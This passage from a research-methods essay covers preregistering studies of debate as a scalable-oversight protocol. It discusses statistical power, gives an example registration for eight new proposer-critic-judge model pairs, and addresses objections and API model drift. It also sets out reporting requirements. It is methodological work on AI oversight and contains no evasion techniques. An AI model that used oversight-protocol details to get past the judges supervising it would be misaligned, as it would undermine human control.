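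In these tasks, every hack was false by design, so its failure on the next model was the desired result. In a study of debate, however, an effect can be real for one pair of models and absent for the next. Suppose debate's true average benefit is 5 points and measured effects have a standard deviation of 7.7 across pairs, as in the five debate results. A new pair would then show a negative effect about 26% of the time, even without any manipulation. One failure therefore isn't enough to tell whether the original researchers tuned their prompts or the models differ.

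Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the protocol misses true effects. Using only the diary task, they resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them. They then compared how often an effect found with one model reappeared with the next model and how often it reappeared when they retested the same model on newly sampled diaries. The confidence intervals overlapped at every strength of effect, and they concluded that waiting for the next model does not detectably reduce statistical power.

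Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two rates are equal. More importantly, this analysis uses the model only to measure an effect in the diaries, so any model that estimates calories well should find it. In oversight research, the models are themselves the subject, so the result doesn't show that a real benefit for one pair of models would appear for another. A confirmatory test therefore needs several new pairs.

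Three held-out pairs are too few to test a predicted sign. If help and harm are equally likely, three unrelated pairs will all match the prediction with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight. Wang's blind test of three judges had a similar weakness. A method with a true average benefit can also fail such a test, because with the values above, all three pairs would improve only 41% of the time. With eight pairs, researchers can allow one miss, since at least seven correct predictions would happen by chance 9 times in 256, or 3.5%. These chance probabilities are one-sided, which is legitimate only if the researchers fixed the direction beforehand.

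### An example registration for eight future pairs

The following registration uses illustrative thresholds and adapts the protocol to the proposer-critic debate that Elasky and colleagues studied. Both models in each pair must be new. If existing models could serve as judges, researchers could run them with older debaters, see how much each tends to benefit from debate, and choose a favorable one.

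| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | We have no outputs from any eligible model, and nobody on the team has early access to one. |
| Claim | In new pairs from a single developer, debate improves the judge's labels on average. |
| Baseline and measure | Debate minus consultancy on the same solutions, in points of macro-F1. |
| Overseen models | General-purpose chat models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI or Z.ai, released after this registration, with a list price of at least $5 per million output tokens. They act as both proposer and critic. |
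| Overseers | Chat models from the same developers, also released after this registration, that cost at most a third as much as the overseen model and solve fewer of 200 practice problems. |
| Forming pairs | We take each developer's first eligible overseen model and its first eligible overseer. No developer supplies two pairs. |
| Prompts and settings | We attach the full text and will not adapt it to any model. |
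| Task items | 500 programming problems, drawn with a published random seed. If the overseen model solves over 90% of the practice problems, we use the attached harder set. |
| Refusals and unreadable outputs | We repeat the request once. A judge's second failure counts as a wrong verdict. If the critic fails twice, the judge decides without it. If the proposer fails twice, we drop the problem from both formats. |
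| Unusable models | If a judge gives no readable verdict on more than 20% of practice prompts, we report this and take the developer's next eligible overseer. |
| Withdrawn models | We alternate debate and consultancy and finish each pair within a week. If a provider withdraws a model midway, we publish the partial results and take the developer's next eligible model for that role. |
| Stopping point | We stop after eight pairs or 12 months and do not analyze the effects before then. If we have fewer than eight pairs, we run the same test and report the lower power. |
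| Primary test | A two-sided t test at the 5% level, with one effect per pair. |
| Result | *Supported:* the average is at least 3 points and its 95% interval lies above zero. *Failed:* the average is below 3 points. *Inconclusive:* anything else. |
| Moderator | We measure the critic-judge gap on the practice problems. We predict a benefit above 5 points where the gap is at least 10 points, and a smaller benefit or none elsewhere. |
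| Pilot history | We attach every existing pair and prompt we tried, with results. |

In each of the five original pairs, both models came from the same developer, so the registered study tests the claim on the kind of pair the existing evidence comes from. A study of pairs that mix developers would need a different selection rule and a broader claim. Taking only one pair per developer also keeps closely related pairs out of the sample.

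The rule for results has these approximate probabilities if pair effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.7 points:

| True average benefit | Supported | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 11% | 86% |
| 5 points | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| 9 points | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Researchers who care about a 5-point benefit should therefore register more pairs or lower the threshold for failure.

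The moderator prediction succeeds if it is right for at least seven of the eight pairs and does better than predicting the same outcome for every pair. If debate helped all eight by more than 5 points, the gap would explain nothing, however many predictions were correct.

### Objections

In an earlier paper that Vaccaro cites, John Horton and colleagues doubted that registration makes sense for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can run hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. Some machine-learning researchers would rather rely on shared code, but this lets others rerun only the version that the original researchers chose to publish. An outsider would have to pay to search for versions that did better or worse.

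Exploration produces most new ideas, and registration could discourage it. Vaccaro's template lets researchers explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They don't need to register anything to read debate transcripts and find out why a judge ignored the critic. If the transcripts lead them to predict that debate will help the next judge that checks the critic's claims, they need to register that prediction.

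Hosted models can change during a study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted model services hourly for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the ratio of harmful to helpful behavior had flipped by the second test, though the model's name was the same.

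*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind the name. A dated version name guards against product drift, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that the configuration behind such a name may still change. Alternating the two formats, as in the example, prevents a change from affecting only one of them. Researchers can also repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of each pair to check for changes. They can avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own machines instead of using someone else's hosted copy.

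Waiting for new models delays the result. Someone who registered on a random day during Thomas and colleagues' study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3. Eight pairs of new models would take much longer, because the example needs a large and a small model from each of eight developers, and the four developers in that study each released between four and six eligible models in just under ten months. The researchers can keep exploring in the meantime. If someone needs an answer sooner, the claim can cover only existing pairs.

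A registration can also be too vague to constrain anything, or researchers can ignore it. Dishonest researchers might file many registrations privately and publish the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, which makes this harder but not impossible. Vagueness is easier to fix. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models keep during training, specified in its registration which results would refute its predictions. It listed every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and reported that two of the seven refuting results had occurred.

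Researchers who add models later can register each addition separately. *Gubernaut* (2026) froze its results for three model families before registering a fourth, so readers can see the results from before the fourth was added. This doesn't remove the bias from stopping when the results look favorable, but it lets readers check for it.

### What the final report must disclose

A registration is of little use if the published paper doesn't say what the researchers ran. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to provide the necessary code and data, but only five of these were complete enough to run. The results of two were partly reproducible, and those of the other three were not reproducible at all.

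Ten of the 18 studies didn't specify the exact model version, and retired models hindered attempts to rerun at least four. For one of the five studies that ran, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Fifteen new runs gave a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Because the original paper didn't specify the GPT-4 version, nobody can tell whether a different version caused the drop.

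For a study of model pairs, the final report should include:

- **Every pair.** List all the pairs the researchers ran, including pilots, failures and pairs they abandoned, with the reason for each exclusion.
- **Versions and dates.** Give each model's full identifier, role, provider, settings and dates of use. For open-weight models, add the file's hash and any compression. Save the raw outputs, because the model may not be available later.
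- **Results for each pair.** Publish the score under each format, the pair effect, its standard error, the number of items and the number of refusals.
- **Deviations.** Link to the dated registration, describe every change and say whether the researchers had already seen the outcomes. Give the result with and without the change.

Williams and colleagues give a good example of the last item. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on OSF before its release and amended them six weeks later, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error that had made one of their baselines too weak. Correcting it raised the p-value for the comparison with that baseline from 0.006 to 0.047. They published both figures and wrote that the corrected result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value was still below 0.05.
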